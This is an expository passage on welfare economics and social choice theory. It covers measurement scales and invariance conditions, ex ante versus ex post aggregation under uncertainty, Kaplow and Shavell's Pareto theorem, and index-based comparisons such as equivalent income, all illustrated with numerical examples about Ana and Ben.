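Step 4 is the weak point in the inference. Suppose a bridge can bear 10 tonnes and a lorry weighs 6. If we record the lorry's mass as 6,000 kilograms, it can still cross, because the limit is then 10,000 kilograms. If the lorry's mass doubles to 12 tonnes, it can't. The number goes up in both cases, but the lorry itself changes only in the second. The bridge's limit doesn't imply that the tonne is the only correct unit of mass.

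In 1977, Sen noticed the same ambiguity about welfare, in a passage that Morreau and Weymark quote. When every welfare number doubles, either we have halved the unit or everyone is twice as well off. Sen thought it reasonable to require the same ranking in the first case, but "quite a restriction" in the second. An ordinary welfare profile contains only numbers, so it doesn't show which has happened.

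Morreau and Weymark use a rule with a minimum acceptable level of welfare to illustrate the problem. If everyone reaches the minimum in both options, the rule compares total welfare. Otherwise, it compares the worst-off positions. The example below applies the rule to Ana and Ben, with the minimum set at 2 in the original unit.

| Case | Minimum | x | y | z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | (1, 12) | (3, 8) | (4, 4) | y, z, x |
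| Unit halved, same welfare | 4 | (2, 24) | (6, 16) | (8, 8) | y, z, x |
| Same unit, welfare doubled | 2 | (2, 24) | (6, 16) | (8, 8) | x, y, z |

In the second row, Ana is still below the minimum in x, and the ranking hasn't changed. In the third row she has reached the minimum, so the rule compares totals. The welfare numbers in the two rows are identical, so a rule that uses only those numbers has to rank the options the same way in both.

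The standard axioms exclude this rule even though no one has judged it unfair. If we switch to a unit twice as large in the third row, where x is best, the numbers go back to (1, 12), (3, 8) and (4, 4). Since only the unit has changed, x must still be best. But these are the numbers in the first row, where y was best, and binary independence requires the same numbers to give the same ranking. The numbers match because the larger unit cancels out a real change, which made Ana and Ben twice as well off as in the first row.

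### Stating a rule relative to a scale

Morreau and Weymark solve this by recording the scale along with the numbers, including what the numbers mean. Pareto indifference and binary independence then apply only when the scale stays the same. They prove that, with an unrestricted domain, these weaker axioms hold exactly when there is one social welfare ordering for each scale. The invariance condition requires only that the orderings for different scales be translations of each other.

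This makes the condition much weaker. Strong Pareto and anonymity no longer single out the utilitarian sum under unit comparability. For one scale, we can choose any ordering that satisfies the other axioms, and the condition then determines the ordering for every other scale.

This helps prioritarians. As we saw, the rule that adds up square roots switches from y to x if we add 10 to every number. If we have only moved the zero, we should also move the rule's starting point and add up √(u − 10), which still picks y. If instead Ana and Ben have each gained 10 units of welfare, the rule picks x, which is reasonable for someone who gives less priority to Ana when she is no longer badly off. The lack of a natural zero therefore doesn't refute the rule, but its defender must say which level of welfare the square roots start from and why that level matters.

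Morreau and Weymark apply the same reasoning to Arrow's theorem. They allow rules that respond to more than one person even if welfare is ordinal and non-comparable, because the interpretation of a scale adds information to people's rankings. But this is a limited escape from the theorem. If Ana's 3 is interpreted as "poor" and Ben's 3 as "excellent", the interpretation provides something very close to the comparison that Arrow left out.

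### One rule for amounts of welfare

Nebel agrees that the standard framework confuses the two kinds of doubling, but objects to a separate rule for each scale. The aim was to find a single rule that ranks distributions of welfare whichever of several equivalent scales we use, and Morreau and Weymark seem to have given up that aim.

Nebel's alternative is to apply the rule to amounts of welfare instead of numbers. Two utils and four shmutils are the same amount, just as 1 kilogram and 1,000 grams are the same mass, so the minimum in the table is the same amount in either unit. The Kolm–Pollak rules, which add up −e^(−γu), need a similar correction. An exponent has to be a plain number, so if u is an amount of welfare, γ must be a value such as 0.1 per util, which is the same as 0.05 per shmutil. The rule then picks y, whichever unit we use. If everyone's welfare really falls by half, it picks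 x.

Constants of this kind are common in science. In an example adapted from Nebel, trees start at 1 metre and double in height every year.

| | Ann's two trees | Ann's average | Bob's two trees | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original times | 1 year and 2 years | 3 m | 1.75 years each | 3.4 m |
| Four times as long | 4 years and 8 years | 136 m | 7 years each | 128 m |

Multiplying all the growing times by four reverses the comparison, but this doesn't make the year a natural unit of time, since we could describe the same growth in months. The law of growth contains a constant, the time a tree takes to double, which stays the same whatever unit we measure it in.

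The two proposals permit the same rankings. The advantage of Nebel's is that the rule stays the same when we change units. But under his proposal, a Kolm–Pollak rule needs a special amount of welfare that we may have no other reason to believe in. Nebel accepts that this counts against such a rule, but thinks it would be unreasonable to reject an attractive rule for that alone.

Adler could reply that ratios of welfare are the only facts that matter morally. Nebel accepts that this may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that we measure welfare on a ratio scale. The boiling point of water, for example, matters to a cook even though the Celsius scale has neither a natural zero nor a natural unit.

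### Ranking welfare without numbers

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, takes the idea further by having a profile assign each person a level of welfare itself, rather than a number that represents it. A person has a level of welfare in the way an object has a mass, whether or not anyone has put a number on it. Any change to such a profile is a real change in someone's welfare, so we can't defend an invariance condition by saying that only the description has changed.

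This matters even if we can only say who is better off than whom. As we saw, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and the invariance condition for level comparability leave only leximin and leximax. Nebel describes a rule that satisfies the first three and uses only the order of welfare levels. It ranks options by how many people are above one special level and breaks ties by leximin. If that level lies between Ana's in z and Ben's in y, one person is above it in x, one in y and nobody in z. Leximin then ranks y above x, so y is best. The rule violates the invariance condition, but it doesn't use information about how much better off anyone is. Similarly, a collector can keep only minerals above a certain hardness without assuming that the hardness scale measures differences between them.

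The theorem for the utilitarian sum also looks weaker in this framework. If levels can't be compared, it makes no sense to suppose that Ana and Ben swap levels, so ordinary anonymity doesn't apply to them. Nebel has to replace it with the principle that equal gains and losses count equally, whoever they go to. Together with strong Pareto, this principle implies the sum without any invariance condition, but anyone who doubts utilitarianism will doubt the principle too.

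### What follows if we can combine amounts of welfare

Adding up welfare makes sense only if amounts of welfare can combine, as lengths do when we lay rods end to end. Nebel suggests one possible definition, on which amounts a and b combine to make c if living a life worth c is just as good for someone as living a life worth a and then a life worth b.

The same utilitarian rule can be a sum on one scale and a product on another. If we replace each number u by 2^u, we combine amounts by multiplying their numbers instead of adding them. The products for x, y and z are then 8,192, 2,048 and 256, which rank the options exactly as the original sums of 13, 11 and 8 do.

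Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, studies what follows if options themselves can combine, for example as periods of history that come one after another. Each person's ranking has to be complete and transitive, and has to satisfy three further axioms:

- It makes no difference how we group the things we combine.
- Adding the same thing to two options doesn't change their order.
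- Enough repetitions of any advantage, however small, outweigh any given disadvantage.

These axioms give each person a ratio scale. In the first setting, comparisons between people are impossible, so everyone has a separate unit. Rules without a dictator still exist, because Nebel lets the ranking of two options depend on how people rank combinations of them, but no such rule can satisfy both strong Pareto and anonymity. Suppose the first number in each pair is Ana's and the second is Ben's. Strong Pareto and anonymity together require both (2, 0) and (0, 2) to be better than both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Because Ana and Ben have separate units, halving her numbers and doubling his can't change the ranking. But this turns (2, 0) into (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 2), so (1, 0) would have to be better than (0, 2), which contradicts the earlier requirement.

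Nebel then requires society's ranking to satisfy the same axioms about combining that each person's ranking satisfies. Together with weak Pareto, these axioms imply that society ranks options by a weighted sum with no negative weights. Because the units are separate, only one person's weight can be positive, as in the earlier proof of Arrow's theorem. That person is a dictator, and society is indifferent whenever the dictator is.

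In the second setting, we can compare any two lives, whoever leads them, and the number of people can vary. Now only a change of unit that applies to everyone leaves the information unchanged, so several people can have positive weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal, which gives classical utilitarianism. It ranks options by total welfare, even when the number of people differs.

An egalitarian can object to applying the second axiom to society's ranking in the same way as to Harsanyi's independence axiom. If y and x both follow an earlier period worth (20, 0), the totals are (23, 8) for y and (21, 12) for x. Ben is now the worse off in both cases, and adding up square roots favours x instead of y. The axiom forbids this reversal. Nebel treats it as an open question whether the axioms hold for society's ranking.

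The framework also excludes the Kolm–Pollak rules from the start because its profiles record only how lives compare with each other. These comparisons stay the same even if everyone's welfare really doubles.

### Invariance as an ethical claim

We can still accept an invariance condition, but we have to defend it as a claim about real changes in welfare. For doubling, the claim is that if everyone became twice as well off in every option, the options should keep their order. This isn't obvious. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm described how the settlement of the 1968 French strikes raised all pay by the same percentage. Labourers on £80 a month got £10 more, and executives on £800 got £100 more. Radicals felt cheated because the gap had grown. Someone who takes the same view of gaps in welfare may prefer a more equal option after everyone's welfare has doubled, even if they didn't prefer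 it before.

Nebel considers two arguments for a general principle that would restore all the invariance conditions. The principle requires the ranking to stay the same whenever a change in welfare preserves every comparison in the chosen framework. One argument is that we could never detect such a change. If everyone were twice as well off as we think in every option, all our comparisons between lives would still be correct, so we might be unable to know a ranking that depended on the difference. Nebel replies that the right ranking need not always be knowable, and that we may sometimes judge which option is better first and use that judgement to learn something about how well off people are.

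The second argument is that there is no difference to detect. Some philosophers say the same about doubling the mass of everything in the universe. But their claim relies on known laws of physics, while the laws that link welfare to the value of outcomes are what the dispute is about. Nebel also doubts that two possibilities must be identical just because we can't tell them apart.

Nebel accepts that, other things being equal, a rule without special levels or amounts is preferable because it is simpler. How much simplicity matters depends on the rule. If we know only how each person ranks the options, we could choose numbers to represent each ranking and add them up, but every number would be arbitrary, and the total would mean no more than an object's mass in grams plus its height in inches. A rule with one minimum level of welfare needs only one such choice, and people can argue about where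 to set the minimum by describing the lives just above and below it.

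## Which rules hold up when outcomes are uncertain

We must make many decisions before we know how well off each person will be. A new drug, for example, may help some patients and harm others, and nobody can say in advance which. To rank such options, we have to average over the possible outcomes and combine people's welfare, and we can do either step first.

An ex ante rule first works out each person's expected welfare, the probability-weighted average of the levels they might have, and then ranks the lists of averages. An ex post rule first values each possible final distribution, and then averages those values. If W is the rule's formula and E stands for the expected value, the two scores are:

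- ex ante: W(E[u₁], …, E[uₙ])
- ex post: E[W(u₁, …, uₙ)]

The two scores can differ under rules that favour the worse off, as we saw with maximin, but they are always equal under the sum, because the average of a total is the total of the averages.

### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi concerns a good that only one person can have. Suppose it would raise its owner's welfare from 0 to 4. We can either give it to Ana or toss a coin between Ana and Ben. The table also includes a third option, in which they share the benefit.

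| Option | Expected welfare | Final welfare | Sum | Square roots, ex ante | Square roots, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets it | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Coin toss | (2, 2) | (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| They share | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Diamond preferred the toss to giving Ana the good outright, because it gives Ben a fair chance. The sum ranks the two equally, and so does any ex post rule that satisfies anonymity, since one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0 either way. The ex ante versions of the square-root rule, leximin and the Nash product rank the toss higher.

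On an egalitarian reading of the example, chances should themselves be distributed fairly. But the ex ante rules also rank the toss equal to sharing, although the toss leaves someone with nothing. An egalitarian who wants both fair chances and equal results would rank sharing first, the toss second and the gift to Ana last. A mixture of the two scores gives that ranking. In *Assessing risky social situations* (working paper 2009, journal article 2010), Fleurbaey objects that such a mixture combines the drawbacks of both approaches.

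Broome replies to Diamond by keeping the ex post order but changing the final welfare numbers to reflect the difference between losing a fair toss and being passed over. If fair treatment is worth 1 to the loser, the toss leads to (4, 1) or (1, 4), so even the sum of welfare is higher with the toss. Broome's account also explains why one toss is enough. By contrast, under a simple ex ante rule, expected welfare is (4, 0) again once the coin has landed in Ana's favour, so we should toss again, and so on after each toss. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal defend the ex ante view by arguing that we should measure chances at one relevant time.

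*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that people accept equal chances followed by unequal treatment in randomized medical trials, where similar patients receive different treatments by lot. It adds that medical ethics permits this only when doctors can't tell beforehand which treatment is better. The trials therefore support using a lottery between options that seem equally good, but they don't show that equal chances can replace equal results.

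### One gamble, two answers

Suppose Ana and Ben can each have a welfare of 4 for certain, or we can toss a coin to decide who gets 8 and who gets 1.

| Rule | Certain (4, 4) | Either result of the toss | Expected welfare from the toss, (4.5, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum of square roots | 4 | 3.83 | 4.24 |
| Nash product | 16 | 8 | 20.25 |
| Lowest level, as in leximin | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |

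The ex post versions of the last three rules rank the toss below (4, 4), although the toss gives everyone higher expected welfare. They therefore violate ex ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better if it gives everyone higher expected welfare, and equally good if it gives everyone the same. The ex ante versions rank the toss above (4, 4), although they rank both its possible results below (4, 4). They therefore violate dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if it leads to a better result whatever happens.

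Leximin has no single score to average, so its ex post version needs a definition. Fleurbaey averages the lowest level across the possible results, then the second lowest, and so on, and applies leximin to these averages. For the toss, the averages are (1, 8), which leximin ranks below (4, 4).

The same conflict arises for any rule that counts an equalizing transfer as an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss between (80, 20) and (20, 80), in which each person has an expected welfare of 50. Such a rule ranks (50, 50) above both results, so by dominance a certain (50, 50) is better than the toss, but by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good.

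Fleurbaey uses climate change to illustrate the problem with giving up dominance. Suppose climate change will benefit either the high latitudes at the expense of the low ones or the reverse, and either way the final distribution will be much worse than it would have been otherwise. If nobody's expected welfare falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call climate change harmless, even though they predict a disastrous outcome.

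Ex ante rules can also lower everyone's expected welfare when we choose after the coin toss. Suppose the toss determines whether the alternative to (4, 4) is (1, 8) or (8, 1). Nothing is uncertain when we choose, so all three egalitarian rules pick (4, 4). Before the toss, a plan to take the unequal option would have given each person an expected welfare of 4.5. We could commit to that plan, but we would then have to knowingly favour the better-off person.

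Researchers who train AI agents to pursue several objectives face the same choice of order. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) describes the ex post order as suited to a single run and the ex ante order as suited to many runs whose rewards accumulate. This makes sense, because if we repeat the toss a hundred times for the same two people, their averages will usually both be close to 4.5, leaving little inequality. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only the ex ante order properly guarantees fair treatment. This seems wrong for a single toss, because one person is sure to end up with 1.

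The order can matter even without a conflict over totals. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) compares the two orders for choosing where to put a facility when the aim is to limit the longest distance anyone travels. Suppose two people live at opposite ends of a one-kilometre street. Choosing an end by coin toss gives each person an expected journey of half a kilometre, the same as a site in the middle, so the ex ante order ranks the two options equally. But with the coin toss, one person always travels the full kilometre, so the ex post order favours the middle.

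### Whether agreement to a gamble should count

The case for ex ante Pareto is that the toss is better from each person's own point of view. Fleurbaey replies that Ana and Ben agree only because neither knows who will lose. However the coin lands, one of them gains 4 and the other loses 3. We don't need to know who loses to rank the options impartially. We already know the final distribution, and that whoever ends up at the bottom would have preferred (4, 4) had they known the result. Since we normally put informed preferences before uninformed ones, Fleurbaey thinks the agreement carries little weight.

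Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, apply the argument to policies that slightly lower everyone's expected welfare but substantially raise the welfare of those who end up worst off. Their real-life example is a decision about mammograms that the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force faced in 2009.

Whether everyone expects to gain can also depend on how we identify people. Before the toss, Ana and Ben each expect 4.5, but "the winner" expects 8 and "the loser" expects 1. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incomplete until we say which descriptions count. If a prospect only has to be better for everyone under some set of descriptions, the principle is equivalent to a version of utilitarianism. If it has to be better for everyone under every set, the principle is more plausible, but it no longer tells us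 to accept the toss.

When people disagree about probabilities, even a utilitarian has reason to ignore unanimous agreement. Suppose a bet gives Ana 6 and Ben 1 if it rains, and Ana 1 and Ben 6 if it doesn't. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent and Ben thinks it is 20 per cent, so each expects 5 and prefers the bet to getting 4 for certain. But the bet gives them a total of 7 whether or not it rains, while the certain option gives them 8. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) allows people to consider several probability estimates equally plausible. If no estimate is among the most plausible for everyone, a planner who respects unanimous preferences must give some people no weight at all. Even slight differences can mean that only one person's preferences count.

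### Risks that everyone shares

Fleurbaey's argument about ignorance doesn't justify every violation of ex ante Pareto. Suppose the toss leads to (1, 1) or (8, 8). Nobody gains at anyone else's expense, and everyone's expected welfare is again 4.5. The ex post square-root rule still rejects the toss, which scores 3.83 against 4 for the alternative. Fleurbaey finds this hard to justify, since the rule overrides everyone's interests for the sake of equality when there is no inequality to prevent.

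The Nash product, its logarithm and the geometric mean rank known outcomes in the same way, but they give different answers under risk. The remedy is to convert each possible outcome into Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, before averaging. For the Nash product with two people, this equivalent is the geometric mean.

| Number we average | Certain (4, 4) | (1, 1) or (6, 6) | (1, 1) or (8, 8) |
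|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 16 | 18.5 | 32.5 |
| Natural logarithm of the product | 2.77 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Each person's expected welfare | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The product rule accepts a gamble that lowers everyone's expected welfare, and the logarithmic rule rejects another that raises it. Of the three rules, only the geometric mean matches expected welfare in both cases. It still rejects the coin toss between (1, 8) and (8, 1), where its value is 2.83.

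Fleurbaey proves that, leaving aside exact ties, only one rule satisfies dominance and also respects expected welfare when everyone shares the same fate. It replaces each possible result with an equal distribution that is just as good, then ranks prospects by the expected value of the welfare level everyone has in that distribution. By dominance, the replacement doesn't change a prospect's value. Everyone then faces the same risk, so we have to rank prospects by expected welfare.

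Because of the conversion, it matters whether people's risks coincide. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of dying young. Each would have a lifetime welfare of 1 if they died young and 4 if they didn't.

| Danger | Expected sum | Expected sum of square roots | Expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them dies young | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Their risks are independent | 5 | 3 | 2.25 |
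| Both die young or neither does | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The geometric mean treats the danger that is certain to kill someone as the worst. Many people would instead choose a danger that could kill everyone. Fleurbaey suggests that they are thinking of the generations who would then never live, and that we should count those generations' welfare separately. If we don't know the probabilities either, how we should spread the risk can depend on the planner's aim. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026), a planner trying to avoid any loss favours equal exposure, while one trying to save at least one individual, as with an endangered species, should concentrate on protecting one individual.

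Some prioritarians can't easily accept Fleurbaey's remedy, because they don't think inequality is bad in itself. Ana faces an even chance of 1 or 8 whether or not Ben gets the same outcome as her, so they have little reason to treat the two cases differently. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Matthew D. Adler*, describes Adler's proposal as maximizing the expected sum of transformed welfare, without any conversion.

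### Risks that only some people take

The remedy has another drawback. Suppose Ana and Ben both have welfare 4, and Ana can take a gamble that leaves her at 1 or 8 with equal probability while Ben stays at 4. The gamble raises her expected welfare to 4.5 and doesn't affect Ben. But it lowers the expected geometric mean from 4 to 3.83, so the rule rejects it, although the rule would accept the same gamble if Ben shared it or if he were left out of the calculation.

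Fleurbaey proves that dominance leads to a weighted sum if we also accept gambles of this kind, where everyone exposed faces the same risk and expects to gain, and nobody else is affected. Ranking known outcomes by their product, for example, leads to a cycle:

1. Ana's gamble is better than (4, 4), because it raises the expected welfare of the only person it affects.
2. A certain (4, 4) is better than a toss between (2.1, 2.1) and (5.7, 5.7), which would lower everyone's expected welfare to 3.9.
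3. That toss is better than Ana's gamble however the coin lands, because 2.1 × 2.1 is more than 1 × 4, and 5.7 × 5.7 is more than 8 × 4.

This is a more serious problem for egalitarians than Harsanyi's theorem, because Ana's gamble has no certain loser. It is also a practical problem, since Ben could be someone who died long ago. Leaving out past generations would make our ranking depend on when we made it.

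Fleurbaey admits that there is probably no easy answer, but thinks the result is less strange than it looks. Under ex post leximin, Ana's gamble is acceptable if Ben's level is below 1 or above 8, because she then stays on the same side of him whatever happens. It is unacceptable if he is at 4, because she may fall below him. If Ben belongs to an earlier generation, refusing this risk resembles the sustainability idea that people should not risk ending up worse off than their ancestors. That makes the rule easier to understand, but doesn't explain why Ana should be protected from falling below someone her choice can't affect.

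### How far risk favours the sum

The table shows which principles each rule satisfies if a person's expected welfare measures how good a prospect is for them.

| Rule | Dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Pareto when all share the same fate | Unaffected people make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expected sum of square roots | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sum of square roots of expected welfare | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
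| Expected equally distributed equivalent | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The assumption about expected welfare is open to Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi. Suppose Ana and Ben again rank gambles by the expected square root of their welfare. An even chance of 1 or 8 then scores 1.91, less than the 2 they get from a certain 4. Both therefore reject the toss between (1, 8) and (8, 1), as does the ex post square-root rule. Ranking by total welfare favors the toss against both their preferences. Adler and Holtug (2025) explain in *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* that Harsanyi's other premises then lead to a prioritarian ranking. But the function that gives priority to the worse off must then match people's caution about their own lives. A prioritarian who wants stronger priority will again have to override unanimous preferences.

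Another argument for the sum starts from background risk. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) shows that a planner who favours gains for individuals and ignores independent risks that are the same in every option must rank known outcomes by a weighted sum. The weights can vary under risk as long as their average stays the same. An egalitarian will reject the requirement to ignore these risks, because it also covers guaranteed additions to one person's welfare. Like unit comparability, it therefore leaves no room for concern about who is worse off.

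In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adler and Holtug defend the ex post form by arguing that any rule that favours equalizing transfers must give up either dominance or ex ante Pareto. The sum avoids this conflict only because it is indifferent to such transfers. If expected welfare is the right measure of a person's prospects, ex ante Pareto seems the better principle to drop, because it lets people's ignorance of who will lose outweigh our knowledge that someone will. Giving up dominance means choosing an option that we know we will judge to be worse. But an egalitarian who drops ex ante Pareto must still either override Ana's interests in her private gamble or let Ben's unchanging welfare decide whether she may take it.

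## Whether an index of goods or capabilities can respect people's preferences

A planner who compares people by an index of goods or capabilities may override everyone's preferences, even when nothing is uncertain, whereas stopping Ana from taking a private gamble overrides the preferences of one person facing a risk.

Suppose Ana has 9 loaves of bread and 1 bottle of wine, and Ben has 1 loaf and 9 bottles. Ana much prefers wine and Ben much prefers bread, so both would like to swap. But if an index scores bundles in the same way for everyone, the swap only exchanges their scores, and anonymity makes the two outcomes equally good. If each person also loses a tenth of a loaf and a tenth of a bottle in the swap, each bundle scores lower than it did before. The rule then ranks the swap below the original division, whatever weights the index gives bread and wine, although both people still prefer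 the swap.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, show that the problem extends beyond indices. Their result covers any rule that gives a score to each complete description of the world. If the score depends on something besides people's welfare, and changes continuously with the amount of some good that everyone wants, the rule sometimes scores an option above one that everyone prefers to it.

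The proof has three steps.

1. Since the score depends on something besides welfare, there are two options, p and q, in which everyone has the same welfare but p scores higher.
2. Give everyone a little more of the good in q. Everyone is now better off than in p.
3. By continuity, if the addition is small enough, the improved q still scores lower than p.

Suppose a rule adds up people's welfare and awards an extra point if punishments fit crimes. Ana and Ben each have a welfare of 5 under either of two legal systems, but punishments fit crimes only in the first, so the systems score 11 and 10. If both people gain 0.1 under the second system, its score rises only to 10.2, so the rule still ranks the first system higher even though both people are better off under the second.

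Sen's case of the motorcyclist's accident gave us a reason to reject Pareto indifference. The theorem shows that if we do, we must also give up either weak Pareto or continuity. We could give up continuity, for instance, by considering punishments only when two legal systems have the same total welfare. But then fitting punishments would never justify even the smallest loss of welfare.

Kaplow and Shavell concluded that no non-welfarist method is compatible with the Pareto principle. *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) objects that this holds only for theories that satisfy conditions of independence and continuity. In a comment on Kaplow and Shavell's article, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) point out that welfarism, as social choice theorists understand it, has two requirements. First, within one society, where people's utility functions are fixed, the ranking must depend only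 on their welfare. Second, the same ordering of welfare lists must apply whatever utility functions people have. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem establishes the first requirement, but the second needs further assumptions, such as independence.

Kaplow and Shavell (2004), replying under the same title again, agreed but called the point irrelevant to their aim. The principle that punishments should fit crimes already violates the first demand, since its supporters won't call two legal systems equally good just because everyone fares equally well under both. Kaplow and Shavell mention the view that policy should focus on capabilities instead of utilities as another target. They are right about an index that ignores people's preferences. But their concession still allows facts about goods to determine how we compare people, as long as we treat two options as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent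 between them.

### When one person has more of everything

Perhaps the trouble is that an index compares too much, since people can reasonably disagree about how many loaves are worth a bottle. Sen suggested an "intersection approach", which calls one person better off than another only if that is true under every relevant way of weighting the goods. If Ben has more of every good than Ana, he is better off under all of them. It then seems safe to say that moving some of his goods to her doesn't make things worse, as long as he still has more of everything.

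Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) prove in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* that even this modest transfer principle conflicts with weak Pareto. Suppose Ana finds one bottle as good as three loaves, and Ben finds one loaf as good as three bottles. We can represent Ana's ranking by loaves + 3 × bottles and Ben's by 3 × loaves + bottles, without assuming that the two scores are comparable.

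| Allocation | Ana's bundle | Ben's bundle | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 loaf, 7 bottles | 6 loaves, 10 bottles | 22 | 28 |
| q | 3 loaves, 8 bottles | 4 loaves, 9 bottles | 27 | 21 |
| r | 10 loaves, 6 bottles | 7 loaves, 1 bottle | 28 | 22 |
| s | 9 loaves, 4 bottles | 8 loaves, 3 bottles | 21 | 27 |

1. Ben has more of both goods in p. Moving 2 loaves and 1 bottle from him to Ana gives q, where he still has more of both, so q is at least as good as p.
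2. Both people prefer r to q, so r is better than q.
3. Ana has more of both goods in r. Moving 1 loaf and 2 bottles from her to Ben gives s, where she still has more of both, so s is at least as good as r.
4. Both people prefer p to s, so p is better than s.

These four judgements form a cycle, so no transitive ranking can contain them all. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that such a cycle exists whenever two people's preferences differ, however slightly. Leaving some options unranked doesn't help, and neither does giving one principle priority and using the other only where the first doesn't rank the options.

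The example relies on a change in total supply, from 7 loaves and 17 bottles in q to 17 loaves and 7 bottles in r. If the supply is fixed, a cycle requires at least three people. Fleurbaey and Trannoy give a three-person example in which no transfer moves more than 2 per cent of the supply of any good.

The conflict disappears if everyone has the same tastes and a suitable function represents those tastes. If Ana and Ben both ranked bundles by the square root of the number of loaves plus the square root of the number of bottles, adding their two scores would satisfy both principles.

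*Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (Brun and Tungodden, 2004) asks whether Sen's intersection approach could rescue Rawls's plan to compare people by an index of primary goods. Such an index conflicts with the Pareto principle, a problem economists call the indexing impasse. An earlier version, *The indexing impasse* (1998), reports that the intersection approach also conflicts with the Pareto principle unless people have identical preferences. The cycle illustrates why. In each of the four allocations, one person has more of both goods, so that person is better off however the goods are weighted.

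We could respond by giving less weight to preferences. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think comparing bundles directly still makes sense where we don't know people's preferences or shouldn't rely on them. A black market in kidneys, for example, can show us how much money would persuade poor people to sell one, but few of us would want to base a judgement of social welfare on that. Ignoring what both people prefer is much harder to justify for ordinary goods such as bread and wine.

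### Comparing people by their indifference curves

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet developed a way to keep the Pareto principle. It uses each person's own preferences to find the indifference curve they have reached, which contains all the bundles they find equally good, and then compares these curves by a common standard. One possible standard is a bundle with equal numbers of loaves and bottles. In p, Ana's score is 22. She would get the same score from 5.5 loaves and 5.5 bottles, so her level is 5.5.

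| Allocation | Ana's level | Ben's level |
|---|---|---|
| p | 5.5 | 7 |
| q | 6.75 | 5.25 |
| r | 7 | 5.5 |
| s | 5.25 | 6.75 |

Applied to these levels, leximin ranks p and r equally and puts both above q and s. The sum and the product give the same ranking. Everyone's preferences count, and the cycle disappears because both transfers now make things worse.

The drawback is that a person can have more of everything than someone else and still count as worse off. In q, Ben has one more loaf and one more bottle than Ana, but his level is lower because most of what he has is wine, which he values little. Ana would gladly swap bundles with him, though he wouldn't agree to it. Anyone who thinks that justice concerns shares of goods will find this hard to accept, but the cycle shows that we can't always favour the person with less of everything and also respect unanimous preferences.

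The approach also gives up binary independence. To compare p with q, we need to know how Ana ranks (1, 7) against (5.5, 5.5), a bundle she has in neither allocation. According to D'Aspremont and Gevers, a concern for equity is difficult to express in Arrow's framework because the options have too little structure and the ranking of two options can't depend on preferences about any others. Once options are bundles of goods, we can relax independence in a way that has a clear meaning. Unlike under relative utilitarianism, the comparison doesn't change when a new option becomes available, because the standard stays fixed.

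In *On the informational basis of social choice* (2003), Fleurbaey argues for a broader account of the information that social rankings use. Besides comparisons of utility, it includes preferences about other alternatives, non-utility features of the options, personal responsibility, people whom a choice doesn't affect, and limits on what is feasible. Invariance conditions on utility numbers concern only the first of these. The levels in the table require a great deal of information about how Ana and Ben each rank bundles, but no comparison of their feelings.

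### Equivalent income

For income and health, a common standard is equivalent income. If a person has income y and health h, and we choose a reference state of health h*, their equivalent income y* is the amount that satisfies

(y, h) ∼ (y*, h*),

where ∼ means that the person is indifferent. If the reference is perfect health, y* is the person's income minus what they would pay to be perfectly healthy. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same chronic illness.

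| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £22,000 |
| Would pay for perfect health | £12,000 | £2,000 |
| Equivalent income with perfect health as the reference | £18,000 | £20,000 |
| Equivalent income with the illness as the reference | £30,000 | £22,000 |

Ana is worse off if perfect health is the reference, because the illness matters so much more to her, but Ben is worse off if the illness is the reference. Critics therefore object that the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice. The result also depends on the reference in the bread and wine example. If we use bundles of wine alone as the standard, Ben is better off than Ana in all four allocations, and the transfer from p to q is an improvement under leximin.

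Adler and Decancq accept that choosing a reference level of health is an ethical decision, but it doesn't have to be arbitrary. They report an argument by Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert that if nobody were ill, we could compare people by income alone, without asking how much they care about health. Suppose Cal and Dana are both healthy and earn £25,000. Cal would need another £20,000 to make up for having an illness, and Dana another £3,000. Using the illness as the reference would give them equivalent incomes of £45,000 and £28,000, although neither of them is ill. Using perfect health avoids this odd result, because both would have an equivalent income of £25,000.

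This is a good reason to choose perfect health, but it doesn't extend easily to goods without a natural best level. For leisure, Adler and Decancq mention using the amount each person would like best. No such level stands out for bread and wine, so the standard for them needs some other defence.

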